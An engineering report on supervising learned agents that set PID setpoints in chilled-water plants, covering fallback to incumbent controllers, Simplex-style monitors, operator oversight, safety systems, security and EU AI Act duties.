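Simulating setpoints before applying them slows decisions. When GPT-5 nano decided after new events, a decision took about two minutes with the simulation and eight seconds with only the format and range check. Mistral 7B took nearly seven minutes with the simulation. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agent and the check worked, but a real plant would keep changing. If the agent has to decide every five minutes, a seven-minute decision produces a setpoint that was checked against out-of-date conditions. In *From Detection to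 Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) therefore set a deadline in their tests on a simulated reactor with PID control, and a safety fallback takes over if no plan passes in time.

The *OperAItor* check also started from an exact copy of the plant, including its active faults. An engineer running a real digital twin would first have to work out what had failed. The rule-based diagnosis in the same study ranked a true fault first in only 14 of the 20 scenarios. If the diagnosis was a pump fault when the condenser had actually lost its cooling, the simulated plant would still have full cooling, and the check could approve a setpoint the real plant cannot handle.

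*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also tests the approach on working equipment, using reinforcement learning agents to control a data centre's cooling system. Several trained agents propose actions, and a digital twin, kept up to date with sensor data, predicts the result of each. The program replaces unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones and selects the best candidate. An engineer can then approve it, change it or choose a more cautious strategy. The system used up to 4.09% less energy than conventional control and met the data centre's service requirements. Because the saving comes from the whole arrangement, it doesn't show how many bad setpoints the simulation caught or how many good ones it rejected.

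## How does control return to the incumbent controller, and when is that safe?

The limits, filters and simulations described so far correct individual setpoints and leave the agent in control. Reversion removes the agent and lets the incumbent controller choose all the setpoints again. Something has to trigger it, the control system has to make the transfer, and someone has to decide when the agent may return.

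### Triggers and watchdogs

BCOOLER reverts to its rules after a serious constraint violation, when it produces no action, or when a person orders it. A fuller list for the chilled-water plant might look like this:

| Trigger | Example | Likely state of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint breach | Supply water above its limit | Already in trouble |
| Lost communication | No new setpoint for 11 minutes | Normal, at the last setpoint |
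| No feasible action | Every candidate breaks a limit | Close to a limit, unless the limits conflict |
| High uncertainty | The agent's networks disagree by more than 0.5 °C | Unfamiliar to the agent, and perhaps to the incumbent |
| Operator command | An operator switches the agent off | Anything |

The local control system has to detect lost communication itself, because a crashed computer cannot report its own failure. It uses a watchdog, a timer that restarts with each new message and triggers the return to the incumbent controller if it runs out. Many industrial PID controllers include one. The controller described in Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000) can take its setpoint from an outside computer, and engineers choose in advance what it does if that computer times out. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes the same function as "mode shedding upon computer failure".

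If the agent decides every five minutes, an 11-minute timeout allows one missed message but triggers after two in a row. Water warming by 0.1 °C per minute gains 1.1 °C in that time.

What restarts the timer also matters. According to a contributor to the user-forum thread *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, one control system reverts if the incoming value does not change within the set time. Taken literally, this rule would treat an agent that correctly keeps requesting 7 °C as failed. If any message restarts the timer, a communications program can hide the agent's crash by repeating its last value. The agent can avoid both problems by sending a counter that goes up by one with each decision.

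A watchdog shows only that the agent is running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on backup controllers, therefore lists such "heartbeat" checks together with checks that incoming data are within a reasonable range.

### Bumpless transfer

The PID loops keep running during a reversion, but their setpoints may jump. Suppose the agent is holding the water at 10 °C and the incumbent's setpoint is 7 °C. With the gains used earlier, the compressor runs at 29% of full output before the transfer. The new setpoint adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the compressor's command, so the compressor goes to full output at once. A transfer that avoids such a jump is called bumpless.

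One way to avoid the jump is to move the setpoint gradually. At 0.5 °C every five minutes, the change takes six steps over 25 minutes, which may be too slow if the water is already too warm. Rosemount's controller has separate rate limits for raising and lowering the setpoint, so engineers can let it fall quickly and rise slowly.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) limits how fast valve commands can change, even when control passes from one controller to another. Its hotel-cooling agent chooses valve positions, not setpoints. Each command can differ by at most 10 percentage points from the last one carried out, whichever controller issued it. A closed valve therefore needs ten decisions, or about 50 minutes, to open fully. The agent has so far run only in shadow mode, in which the system records its choices without carrying them out.

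The incumbent may also have an integral term that needs attention. Suppose the incumbent is a PI controller that picks the water setpoint $r$ to keep the air leaving the coils at 14 °C:

$$r = r_b - K e - I.$$

Here $e$ is the air temperature minus 14 °C, $r_b$ is a base value of 9 °C, $K$ is 2, and the integral term $I$ grows by $0.1e$ per minute. While the agent is in control, the incumbent's output has no effect, but its integral may keep growing. If it does, and the air stays at 14.5 °C for four hours, $I$ reaches 12. At the handover, the incumbent computes a water setpoint of 9 − 1 − 12 = −4 °C. A range limit raises this to 5 °C, and the setpoint stays there until the integral unwinds.

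The remedy is to reset the integral at the moment of transfer, so that the incumbent's first request equals the setpoint already in force, $r_A$:

$$I = r_b - K e - r_A.$$

If $r_A$ is 10 °C, $I$ becomes −2 and the incumbent's first setpoint is 10 °C. The integral then lowers the setpoint by 0.05 °C per minute while the air stays at 14.5 °C. The calculation requires the setpoint that the loop is using after all limits, which Rosemount's controller sends back to the outside computer.

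A bumpless transfer is the wrong choice if the agent's setpoint caused the emergency. The incumbent controller would start from the same bad value and correct it slowly, when the plant needs a sudden move to colder water.

### The Simplex architecture

The incumbent also has to take over early enough. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents a design for this called Simplex, which was meant to make it safe to upgrade the software of a running plant. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a research department demonstrates better setpoints on a pilot plant, but the factory never adopts them because the last attempt to change its control program stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

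Simplex runs the new controller with a trusted one standing by, and a monitor watches the plant and switches to the trusted controller before the new one can cause damage. Safety then depends on the monitor and the trusted controller, no matter how many errors the new one contains. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to insert bugs into a program that was balancing a pendulum, and the bugs did not degrade the control. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) extends the idea beyond controllers. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

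The monitor cannot wait for a limit to be broken. A rover two metres from a wall has not hit anything, but if it needs three metres to brake, it is going to. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable states as the largest set $R$ for which

$$s\in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s))\in R \qquad\text{and}\qquad R\cap U=\varnothing.$$

Here $s$ is the state of the plant, $\beta$ is the trusted controller, $f$ gives the next state and $U$ is the set of unsafe states. If the trusted controller takes over while the plant is in $R$, the plant stays in $R$ and never becomes unsafe. The monitor needs time to react, so it has to switch before the plant reaches the edge of $R$. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink $R$ by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length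 of a time step.

In the chilled-water plant, suppose the water must stay at or below 12 °C and can warm by at most 0.1 °C per minute. The monitor needs five minutes to detect a problem and make the transfer, and the incumbent needs ten more to stop the rise. The switch must therefore come at

$$12 - 0.1\times(5+10) = 10.5\ \text{°C}.$$

The agent's permitted range goes up to 11 °C, but setpoints above 10.5 °C are unusable. Even 10.5 °C is too high, because any small disturbance would trigger a reversion. The load change in the earlier example warmed the water by 0.17 °C, so the highest practical setpoint would be about 10.3 °C.

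The switching temperature is sensitive to each of these numbers:

| Fastest rise | Detection and transfer | Time to stop the rise | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C/min | 5 min | 10 min | 10.5 °C |
| 0.1 °C/min | 1 min | 10 min | 10.9 °C |
| 0.1 °C/min | 5 min | 20 min | 9.5 °C |
| 0.2 °C/min | 5 min | 10 min | 9.0 °C |

Checking the water every few seconds, instead of once per decision, therefore restores most of the half degree the agent lost. The calculation is also conservative because it assumes that the water keeps warming at the full rate until the incumbent stops it. If the warming instead slows evenly over the ten minutes, the water gains only 0.5 °C and the switch can wait until 11 °C.

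Whether the plant can recover depends on how much longer each chiller must stay off as well as on the water temperature, so the monitor has to track both. Suppose the agent switched off a chiller ten minutes ago, and the two-hour minimum off time also applies to the incumbent. If the remaining chillers cannot carry a rising load, the water may keep warming for another 110 minutes. At 0.1 °C per minute, it would gain 11 °C, and no setpoint in the agent's range would be low enough to offset that.

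### Run-time assurance

Hobbs and colleagues use the term run-time assurance for Simplex and related designs, in which a separate mechanism overrides an unverified controller when necessary for safety. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes run-time assurance as a common architecture for controllers that use machine learning.

The monitor can use a safe region that engineers calculated beforehand, or it can run a simulation at each decision. In the simulation, the backup controller takes over right after the agent's next choice, and the monitor allows that choice only if the backup controller brings the process to a safe state. This resembles a predictive safety filter, except that the monitor tests the backup controller instead of searching for a safe plan. Rosenthal's check on the distillation column did not test whether another controller could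 return the column to a safe state.

Simulating the incumbent's takeover can recover some of the range. On a cool night with spare chiller capacity, the incumbent might stop the temperature rise in three minutes instead of ten, so the switch could wait until 11.2 °C. The incumbent does not need to be proven safe in advance, as long as each simulated takeover succeeds and the model is accurate.

The tutorial's main example is a system that keeps F-16 fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and pilots' acceptance depended on this order. One pilot said a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the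 system off. The designers made it act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, later than an alert pilot would.

Chiller plants can return control to the incumbent controller earlier, but each false alarm loses some of the agent's savings. A manager who sees many false alarms may also raise the switching temperature without recalculating the margin.

### Choosing a fallback

Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* lists three things an industrial PID controller can do when its setpoint source fails. It can hold the last setpoint, use a preset one, or adopt the last measured value as the setpoint. The old rules are a fourth option:

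| Fallback | Works well if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Last setpoint | The connection drops in steady conditions | That setpoint caused the problem, or the load changes |
| Preset setpoint, e.g. 7 °C | Engineers want one simple state they can test beforehand | The chillers that are running cannot reach it |
| Last measured temperature | The plant must avoid any jump | The water is already too warm |
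| Old rules | The outage is long and conditions change | The rules are out of date |

The best choice depends on the trigger. After a lost connection, the plant might hold the last setpoint for 15 minutes in case the agent reconnects, then hand control to the rules. After a constraint breach, a preset setpoint is usually better, because holding the last one can prolong the problem, as it did in Rosenthal's drifting runs.

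A broken sensor needs a different response, because no setpoint will help. Rockwell Automation's settings can hold the actuator at its last position or move it to a preset one. Returning control to the rules may not help much, because they probably use the same sensor.

### Is the incumbent safe?

Simplex assumes that engineers have verified the trusted controller for every state in which it may take over. A plant's old rules have rarely been verified this thoroughly. Their long record shows that they work in the conditions they produced, but the agent may have moved the plant into different ones. BCOOLER, for example, often ran the condenser water colder than the rules' fixed target. Engineers can test handovers from such conditions by deliberately returning control to the rules on a mild day, with staff watching.

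The incumbent may also become less suitable over time. If the agent adapts to ageing chillers every day while the incumbent's rules stay the same, the difference may go unnoticed until control returns to the rules. BCOOLER's trial avoided this by alternating daily between the two controllers. A permanent installation could run the rules one day in 30 to compare them regularly with the agent. If the agent saves 10%, this reduces the average saving by about 0.3 percentage points.

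Reversions also tend to happen under difficult conditions. A heatwave can make the networks' predictions diverge and leave no acceptable candidates, so the incumbent takes over when the water is warm and there is little spare capacity. If it then needs 20 minutes to stop the rise instead of ten, the switch should have happened at 9.5 °C, so engineers need to measure the recovery time under heavy load. If high uncertainty is the only trigger and the plant is still well inside its recoverable states, freezing the setpoints and handing over after the disturbance has passed may be safer.

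Sometimes the incumbent does no better than the agent. Luo and colleagues found that some constraints were so tight that both BCOOLER and the rule-based controller violated them. In that situation, switching back to the incumbent disturbs the system without ending the violation.

### Switching back and forth

Suppose the incumbent cools the water by 0.1 °C per minute and the agent lets it warm at the same rate. If the agent regains control as soon as the water drops below 10.5 °C, control may switch between them every minute or two. If the agent has to wait until the water reaches 9.5 °C, a full cycle takes 20 minutes. A gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, slows the switching but does not stop it, because the agent still lets the water warm toward a temperature above the monitor's limit.

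Rapid switching wears out equipment, and it can also make the plant unstable even if both controllers are stable. Let $p$ and $q$ be errors in two measurements, and suppose that at each decision

- controller A changes $(p,q)$ to $(3q,\,0)$
- controller B changes $(p,q)$ to $(0,\,3p)$.

Either controller alone removes every error in two decisions. If they alternate at every decision, starting with A, the errors go from (0, 1) to (3, 0), (0, 9) and (27, 0), tripling each time. In this example, keeping each controller in control for at least two decisions, a minimum dwell time, brings the errors to zero.

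The surest way to prevent repeated switching is to make it harder for the learned controller to regain control than to lose it. In the original Simplex design, according to Phan and colleagues, the trusted controller stays in control permanently once it takes over. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched designs, which stay with the backup until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time or a person's approval. Ali and colleagues' agent can take control after at least five hours with a predicted violation rate below 0.40, and it loses control if the measured rate reaches 0.60. The gap between these thresholds is less protective than it looks, since an agent with a predicted rate of 0.39 could still have a measured rate above 0.60.

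Phan and colleagues propose returning control to the agent only if a simulation shows that it would not trigger another reversion within a set time. This deals with the cause of the cycle if the simulation is accurate. A simpler version waits until the plant is far enough from the switching boundary.

They also retrain the agent while the trusted controller is in charge. In their tests on a simulated pendulum, one group of agents learned from the safe actions that had replaced their own, and the other received a penalty for each unrecoverable action. In test runs from 1,000 starting positions, the first group proposed an unrecoverable action every time and the second group never did. A plant's records should therefore also include the agent's rejected setpoints, marked as failures.

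Before the agent returns, it could go through a last step taken from Sha and colleagues' procedure for upgrades. In that procedure, the new program receives live measurements while the monitor checks its output without using it, and the program takes over only once that output has settled.

### Blending the two controllers

Instead of switching, a plant can mix the two controllers' requests:

$$r=\lambda r_A+(1-\lambda)r_I,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1,$$

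where $r_A$ is the agent's setpoint, $r_I$ is the incumbent's and $\lambda$ is the confidence in the agent. If the agent asks for 10 °C and the incumbent for 7 °C, a confidence of 0.7 gives 9.1 °C. As confidence falls, control moves gradually to the incumbent.

Switching abruptly between controllers can be harmful. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a heart pacemaker, where a jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute can make a patient dizzy. The paper's blended controller for a small car left the track 60% less often than the learned controller alone. The paper recommends blending only for systems that can tolerate brief violations, because the unverified controller keeps some influence near the limit.

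The confidence can come from the agent's own estimate of its future reward, as in *Development of Algorithms for Augmenting and Replacing Conventional Process Control* (2022), which tests the idea on a benchmark reactor. But this estimate may be too high in unfamiliar situations. *Augmented Control Using Reinforcement Learning and Conventional Process Control* (2023) instead bases the weight on the recent performance of both controllers, and conventional control takes over fully if the agent's performance deteriorates. Judging each controller separately is difficult because the plant responds only to their combined output, so its measurements do not show what either would have achieved alone.

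Blending can also destabilise a plant. An equal mixture of controllers A and B changes $(p,q)$ to $(1.5q,\,1.5p)$, so the errors grow by half at every decision. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a fixed mixture can be unstable even if each controller is stable alone. Its remedy is to let confidence in the agent fall but never rise. The paper proves that the plant then remains stable if it is close enough to a known linear model. However, confidence lost during one disturbance cannot be regained.

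Some choices cannot be blended. If the agent selects one chiller and the rules require two, the plant has to follow either the agent or the rules.

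## Can operators stop a bad setpoint in time, and what protects the plant if they do not?

Automatic reversion catches only the faults for which engineers wrote a trigger. An operator may catch others, and can have three different powers over the agent:

| Operator's power | If the operator does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each setpoint | The old setpoint stays | Takes constant effort |
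| Refuse a setpoint | The new setpoint takes effect | Works only if the operator notices in time |
| Switch the agent off | The agent carries on | Needs an incumbent that can take over |

In advisory mode, an operator must approve each setpoint before it takes effect, so a distracted operator wastes energy by leaving old setpoints in place. In closed-loop mode, the agent applies each setpoint unless the operator refuses it or switches the agent off, so a distracted operator lets bad setpoints through.

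### From advice to closed-loop control

Google tried both modes, and *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory system. Some of its neural networks predicted energy use, and others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that the recommended settings would stay within limits. In a test on a live data centre, following the recommendations cut cooling energy by 40%.

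The advice was evidently good, and it taught the operators some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they found it too much work to carry out by hand. Gamble and Gao report that Google moved to closed-loop mode after the operators asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

Their complaint is understandable. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and each of BCOOLER's decisions had twelve values. If an operator needs two minutes to check and enter one decision, the work takes more than three hours. Entering new setpoints only once an hour reduces this to 16 minutes, but each setpoint then stays in force while the weather and the load change. Spending ten seconds on every decision also takes 16 minutes, but that is too little time to check twelve values.

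A compromise is to require approval only for high-impact or safety-critical actions, as *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) does in its discussion of AI in critical infrastructure. In the chilled-water plant, the operator might have to approve every chiller shutdown and any setpoint more than 2 °C from the incumbent's, while other changes take effect without approval.

### How quickly an operator has to act

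To stop a bad setpoint, the operator has to notice it, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it. If these steps take 6, 5, 2 and 2 minutes, the agent makes three more decisions in those 15 minutes. Refusing the original setpoint no longer helps by then, so the operator has to switch the agent off.

In the previous section's example, the water could warm by 0.1 °C per minute and the incumbent needed ten minutes to stop the rise. To stay within the 12 °C limit, the water must then be no warmer than

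$$12-0.1\times(15+10)=9.5\ \text{°C}$$

when the problem starts. An automatic monitor that reacted in five minutes allowed 10.5 °C. If the operator is busy with another machine and takes 40 minutes, the figure falls to 7 °C, which is the incumbent's own setpoint. A plant that relied on this operator alone could not safely let the agent raise the temperature at all.

The control system could display each setpoint for two minutes before applying it, so the operator can refuse it. But the operator would have to check the screen every five minutes, and the agent would be acting on older readings, which can make its corrections unstable.

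Slow drift gives the operator more time to act but is harder to notice. If the agent raises the setpoint by 0.1 °C at each decision, it takes 3 hours and 20 minutes to go from 7 to 11 °C. No single step looks wrong, and someone who comes on shift when the setpoint is 9 °C may take that for normal. A better display would show the gap between the agent's setpoint and the one the incumbent would choose. An alert at a gap of 2 °C would warn the operator after 100 minutes.

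CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other security agencies, for owners of computers that control physical equipment. For AI that changes the control logic, the guidance recommends adding points where a person has to step in, for example when a measurement crosses a safety threshold.

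### How well people monitor automation

People who monitor reliable automation tend to check it too rarely and miss its failures, a habit psychologists call complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that researchers have observed complacency in experts as well as novices, and that it is more likely when the automation is highly reliable and does not explain its behaviour. In one experiment it cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people who did the task by hand.

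Long shifts add to the problem. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, several studies show that people cannot watch effectively for rare, unpredictable events for hours. An agent that chooses one bad setpoint a month makes 8,639 acceptable decisions for each bad one. As the agent improves, operators get less practice at catching its errors and have more reason to stop looking for them.

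Much of this research concerns pilots and automation in general, and evidence from process control rooms is more limited. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an encouraging control-room experiment with a system, partly based on reinforcement learning, that advised operators during plant upsets. The operators reported a lower workload and were more aware of the plant's state. But they were already dealing with a problem, which is easier than staying alert while an agent runs the plant well.

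Ranjan and Kaisare, in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions* (2020), observe that few studies have tried to measure the difficulties operators have with MPC. To do this, they built a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator. An MPC controller chooses temperature setpoints for PI loops, as a learned supervisor would. The software records the operator's every keystroke and mouse click.

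Trust also depends on how confident operators are in themselves. *Understanding Is Key* describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which people who had more confidence in their own skill than in the automation ran the plant by hand. When faults made the plant too hard to manage, they turned to the automation, even though the automation was unreliable. Operators who did the same with a learned supervisor would hand it control in unusual conditions, for which it may have little training data.

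CISA lists alarm load and loss of manual skill as further risks, but gives no figures for either. An energy-saving agent is likely to set off more alarms because it runs the plant closer to its limits. If an alarm sounds at 10.5 °C, a disturbance that warms the water by 0.17 °C triggers it when the agent is holding the water at 10.4 °C, but not when the incumbent is holding it at 7 °C. Raising the alarm threshold would prevent these alarms but leave the operator less time to respond.

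Operators can also be wrong about which controller is in charge, an error known as mode confusion. An operator who does not notice a reversion, for example, may wait for the agent to correct a temperature it no longer controls. The operators' existing screen should therefore show where the current setpoint came from and when it was set.

Phister worried in 1959 that operators would lose their manual skills. CISA recommends training to prevent this, including practice in checking the AI's output against other sensors or the operator's own senses.

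### Operators who switch off good controllers

Operators can also make the opposite error and reject a good setpoint because it is unfamiliar. Google's agent learned to produce colder water than usual in winter, which surprised the operators but reduced the energy needed for cooling. BCOOLER's requests for 47 °F water, which corrected for a difference between sensors, would have looked like a mistake to an operator who knew only the 45 °F limit.

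Refusing individual good setpoints by mistake loses much less of the energy savings than switching the agent off. If one setpoint in a thousand is bad, and the operator refuses 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones, the operator refuses about 55 good setpoints for every bad one refused. If the agent saves 40 kW, each mistaken refusal loses at most five minutes of savings, or 3.3 kWh, so the 55 together lose at most about 185 kWh. Switching the agent off for a month loses 28,800 kWh.

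Experience with conventional advanced control, mostly MPC, suggests that long shutdowns are a real danger. An old article, Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, cites a Shell survey in which such controllers ran 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants in which they ran 77% of the time. That is equivalent to 51 and 84 days a year out of service, though not all of this was the operators' choice. The article also estimates what happens to MPC applications after installation:

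- 25% fail within months.
- 40% fail within about three years, with inadequate support and no monitoring.
- 25% keep delivering benefits, but smaller ones, with good support and no monitoring.
- 10% deliver growing benefits, with adequate support and online monitoring.

These estimates may be too gloomy, since the article's second part presents a software product for maintaining MPC.

Operators often have sensible reasons for switching off a controller. *Switching off* describes several causes, drawing on Boder's 39 years in industry, the later part as a control consultant. Sometimes the controller lacks a constraint that matters to the operators, or its model no longer fits the plant. Sometimes a shift missed the training, or the operators prefer to run the unit themselves. They also tend to switch off a whole controller when only one part is performing badly, so large controllers are affected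 more. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) adds that plants sometimes disable advanced control after an incident it did not cause.

Operators can also effectively disable a controller by narrowing the limits it works within. At one refinery, Boder found an optimiser that had been off for a long time. Over the years, operators had tightened the upper and lower limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimiser had almost nothing left to adjust. He calls such tightening the most common problem he has seen with these controllers. In the chilled-water plant, an operator who narrows the range from 5–11 °C to 6.8–7.2 °C has in effect returned to a fixed setpoint, although the screen still shows the agent as active.

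A few sites therefore let operators switch the controller on and off but not change most of its limits. Boder notes that this forces engineers to deal with the underlying problem, because a controller that is off is more visible than one with tight limits. The restriction also stops good operators from adjusting limits for valid reasons.

A useful compromise for a learned supervisor is to let operators narrow a range for one shift if they record the reason, then restore the old range. Engineers would learn from these reasons which constraints are missing. Explanations of the agent's choices may also help, but CISA considers it an open question whether current explanation methods are good enough for industrial control.

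### Protection that does not depend on a veto

Process plants have several layers of protection against dangerous conditions. An alarm alerts the operator to an abnormal measurement, but someone still has to act. An interlock acts automatically, for example by stopping a compressor when the water gets too cold. A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the plant to a safe state, and engineers have to show how reliably it does so.

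The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's main standard for these systems, limits how much protection engineers may credit to an ordinary control system (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2003). The credited risk reduction must be less than a factor of 10 unless engineers build the control system to the safety standard. They should also consider that the control system may itself have started the dangerous event. If the agent's range limits, reference governor and automatic reversion all run in the ordinary control system, their combined credit must be less than a factor of 10, however sophisticated they are.

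The failure probabilities of protection layers can be multiplied together only if the layers fail independently. On a night with little load, a chiller at full output could freeze its water and burst its tubes. Suppose the water gets dangerously cold once a year, and an interlock then fails to stop the compressor 1% of the time. The tubes would burst about once in 100 years.

Now suppose the interlock uses the same temperature sensor as the PID loop, and the sensor sticks at a warm reading once in 20 years. The loop runs the compressor at full output, and the interlock gets the same warm reading and does nothing. The tubes then burst about once in 17 years, and better interlock logic would hardly help. IEC permits a shared device in such a case only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

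The agent can also make a burst more likely, even with a good interlock, by creating more situations in which the interlock has to act. If the agent's colder setpoints bring the water to the danger point three times a year instead of once, the original interlock with its own sensor allows a burst about once in 33 years instead of once in 100. The standard requires engineers to record what places demands on a safety system and how often they expect those demands, so they should review those figures when they install an agent.

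Safety logic is kept separate from control logic partly because control software changes more often. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) lists this among five reasons for separation, along with avoiding failures common to both systems, easier assessment, cyber-security and less analysis. An agent that retrains every day is an extreme case of frequent change. If its code shared a processor with the interlocks, engineers would have to show that no update could affect the interlocks.

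The agent may read the safety system's status to detect when a machine has tripped. It should not be able to change a trip point, bypass an interlock, or reset an interlock after a trip. Under the 2003 edition, the plant normally stays in its safe state until a reset, and operators have an emergency stop that does not depend on the safety system's logic.

Alarms add less protection if the plant relies on the same operator to veto setpoints, because an operator too busy with another emergency to catch a bad setpoint may also miss the alarm. Interlocks do not depend on the operator, but they act only at hard limits, so they do not stop a setpoint that causes only discomfort or extra expense.

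### The setpoint connection as a security risk

A closed-loop agent needs permission to write setpoints, so an intruder who gains that permission can write them too. The risk is greater when the agent runs outside the plant, as Google's cloud-based agent did.

CISA recommends that plants send data out to AI systems without giving those systems persistent access to the control network. A plant can follow this recommendation fully in advisory mode by having a person read the recommended setpoint on a separate screen and enter it by hand, but not in closed-loop mode, because the AI system has to send setpoints back into the control network.

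Engineers can run the agent on a computer inside the plant, or have a local program collect new setpoints from an outside server every five minutes. In the second arrangement, the local program, not the server, opens each connection. The local program should accept only the agreed setpoints and apply the range and rate limits again. The agent's account should have no permission to change those limits, the PID gains or the alarm thresholds.

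Local limits restrict an intruder with the agent's password to what a badly behaved agent could do, unless that password also allows changes to the limits. False sensor data can mislead the agent even if the attacker has no password for writing setpoints, but the local limits still apply to the setpoints the agent chooses.

CISA also recommends giving the AI its own identity in the plant's logs, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of operators and other machines. Buyers should ask whether a product can run without a constant connection to the vendor, and make sure that the operator can disable its AI features even during a network outage.

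The connection can also threaten the safety system. The 61508 Association warns that cyber risks increase as control and safety systems become more integrated, and that an engineering workstation shared by both systems is a particular problem. Intruders who enter through the agent's server might reach such a workstation and change both the setpoints and the interlocks meant to protect the plant from bad setpoints.

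### Standards and law

IEC 61511 remains the main reference, but the 2003 edition is out of date. IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition of part 1, with a 2017 amendment, in the set sold since February 2026. A third edition of IEC 61508, the broader standard behind IEC 61511, is due in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft from IEC clarifies how AI fits into its scope.

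Guidance specific to AI is at an earlier stage. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it describes methods but does not set requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to design one, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. A learned supervisor with separate interlocks is an example of the third case. A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. The comment period on a draft of its part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026.

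The European Union's AI Act imposes oversight duties on high-risk systems, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, narrows the category of safety components by excluding systems used solely for performance optimisation without a safety role, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that saves energy in an office building is therefore probably exempt, but one that sets temperatures for a district-heating network might not be if a failure could leave homes dangerously cold in winter.

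The European Commission's draft guidelines seem to go further. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, the only critical infrastructure AI they cover is AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, which would exclude optimisation. The final guidelines may differ, because consultation on the draft ended in June 2026, before the amended law was adopted.

The duties for the listed high-risk uses, including these utilities, apply from 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that most listed systems already on the market by then are covered only if they change substantially afterwards. The duties for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

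Where the duties apply, Article 14 of the Act requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override or reverse its output, and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign competent, trained staff with enough authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that this presupposes a degree of control over AI agents that is hard to establish in practice. For example, an operator can reverse a setpoint in a moment, but the water may take half an hour to cool again.

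*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that, under the Commission's draft, a system with a person in the process stays in the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. An operator who has ten seconds to enter twelve recommended values would be a doubtful safeguard under that test, even in advisory mode.

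## What is lost when the agent cannot move actuators directly?

An agent that sends setpoints to PID loops gives up some useful actions. An agent that moves valves, dampers and compressors directly can act faster and combine its moves more freely, but no loop corrects the plant between its decisions.

### What a setpoint cannot do

In principle, an agent could make a compressor do almost anything through its setpoint, if it knew the loop's gains and could change the setpoint continuously. Suppose that the electricity price jumps while the chilled water is at 7 °C and the compressor is at 71% of full output. The agent wants to run the compressor at 40% for the next ten minutes. With the gains used earlier, the setpoint after $t$ minutes would have to be

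$$r(t) = 9.2 - 1.57\,e^{-t/4}\ \text{°C}.$$

A direct agent would set the compressor to 40% and leave it there. To do the same through the setpoint, an agent would have to raise it immediately to 7.63 °C and then smoothly to 8.75 °C over the next five minutes. An agent that decides every five minutes, with a rate limit of 0.5 °C, can only step to 7.5 °C. The compressor then drops to 46%, is back at 61% two minutes later and settles at 64%. The loop undoes most of the cut because it holds temperature, not power.

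But direct control handles disturbances worse in the same plant. In the earlier example, a higher load would have warmed the water by 1 °C without the PI loop, which limited the rise to 0.17 °C. If the agent instead fixes the compressor's output for five minutes at a time, the water can warm by 0.71 °C before the next decision. To match the loop, the agent would have to react within about 45 seconds.

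A supervisor is also limited by a badly tuned loop beneath it. In a comparison by Yokogawa (2023), which makes plant control systems, an automatically tuned PID controller took about 30 minutes to settle, and a learned agent in direct control took about 10. With a supervisor above that PID controller, each setpoint change would take about half an hour to have its full effect. However, Yokogawa sells the learned controller. Retuning a slow loop is also usually easier than replacing it, and an experienced engineer might have tuned this PID loop better.

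### The same algorithms with and without PID loops

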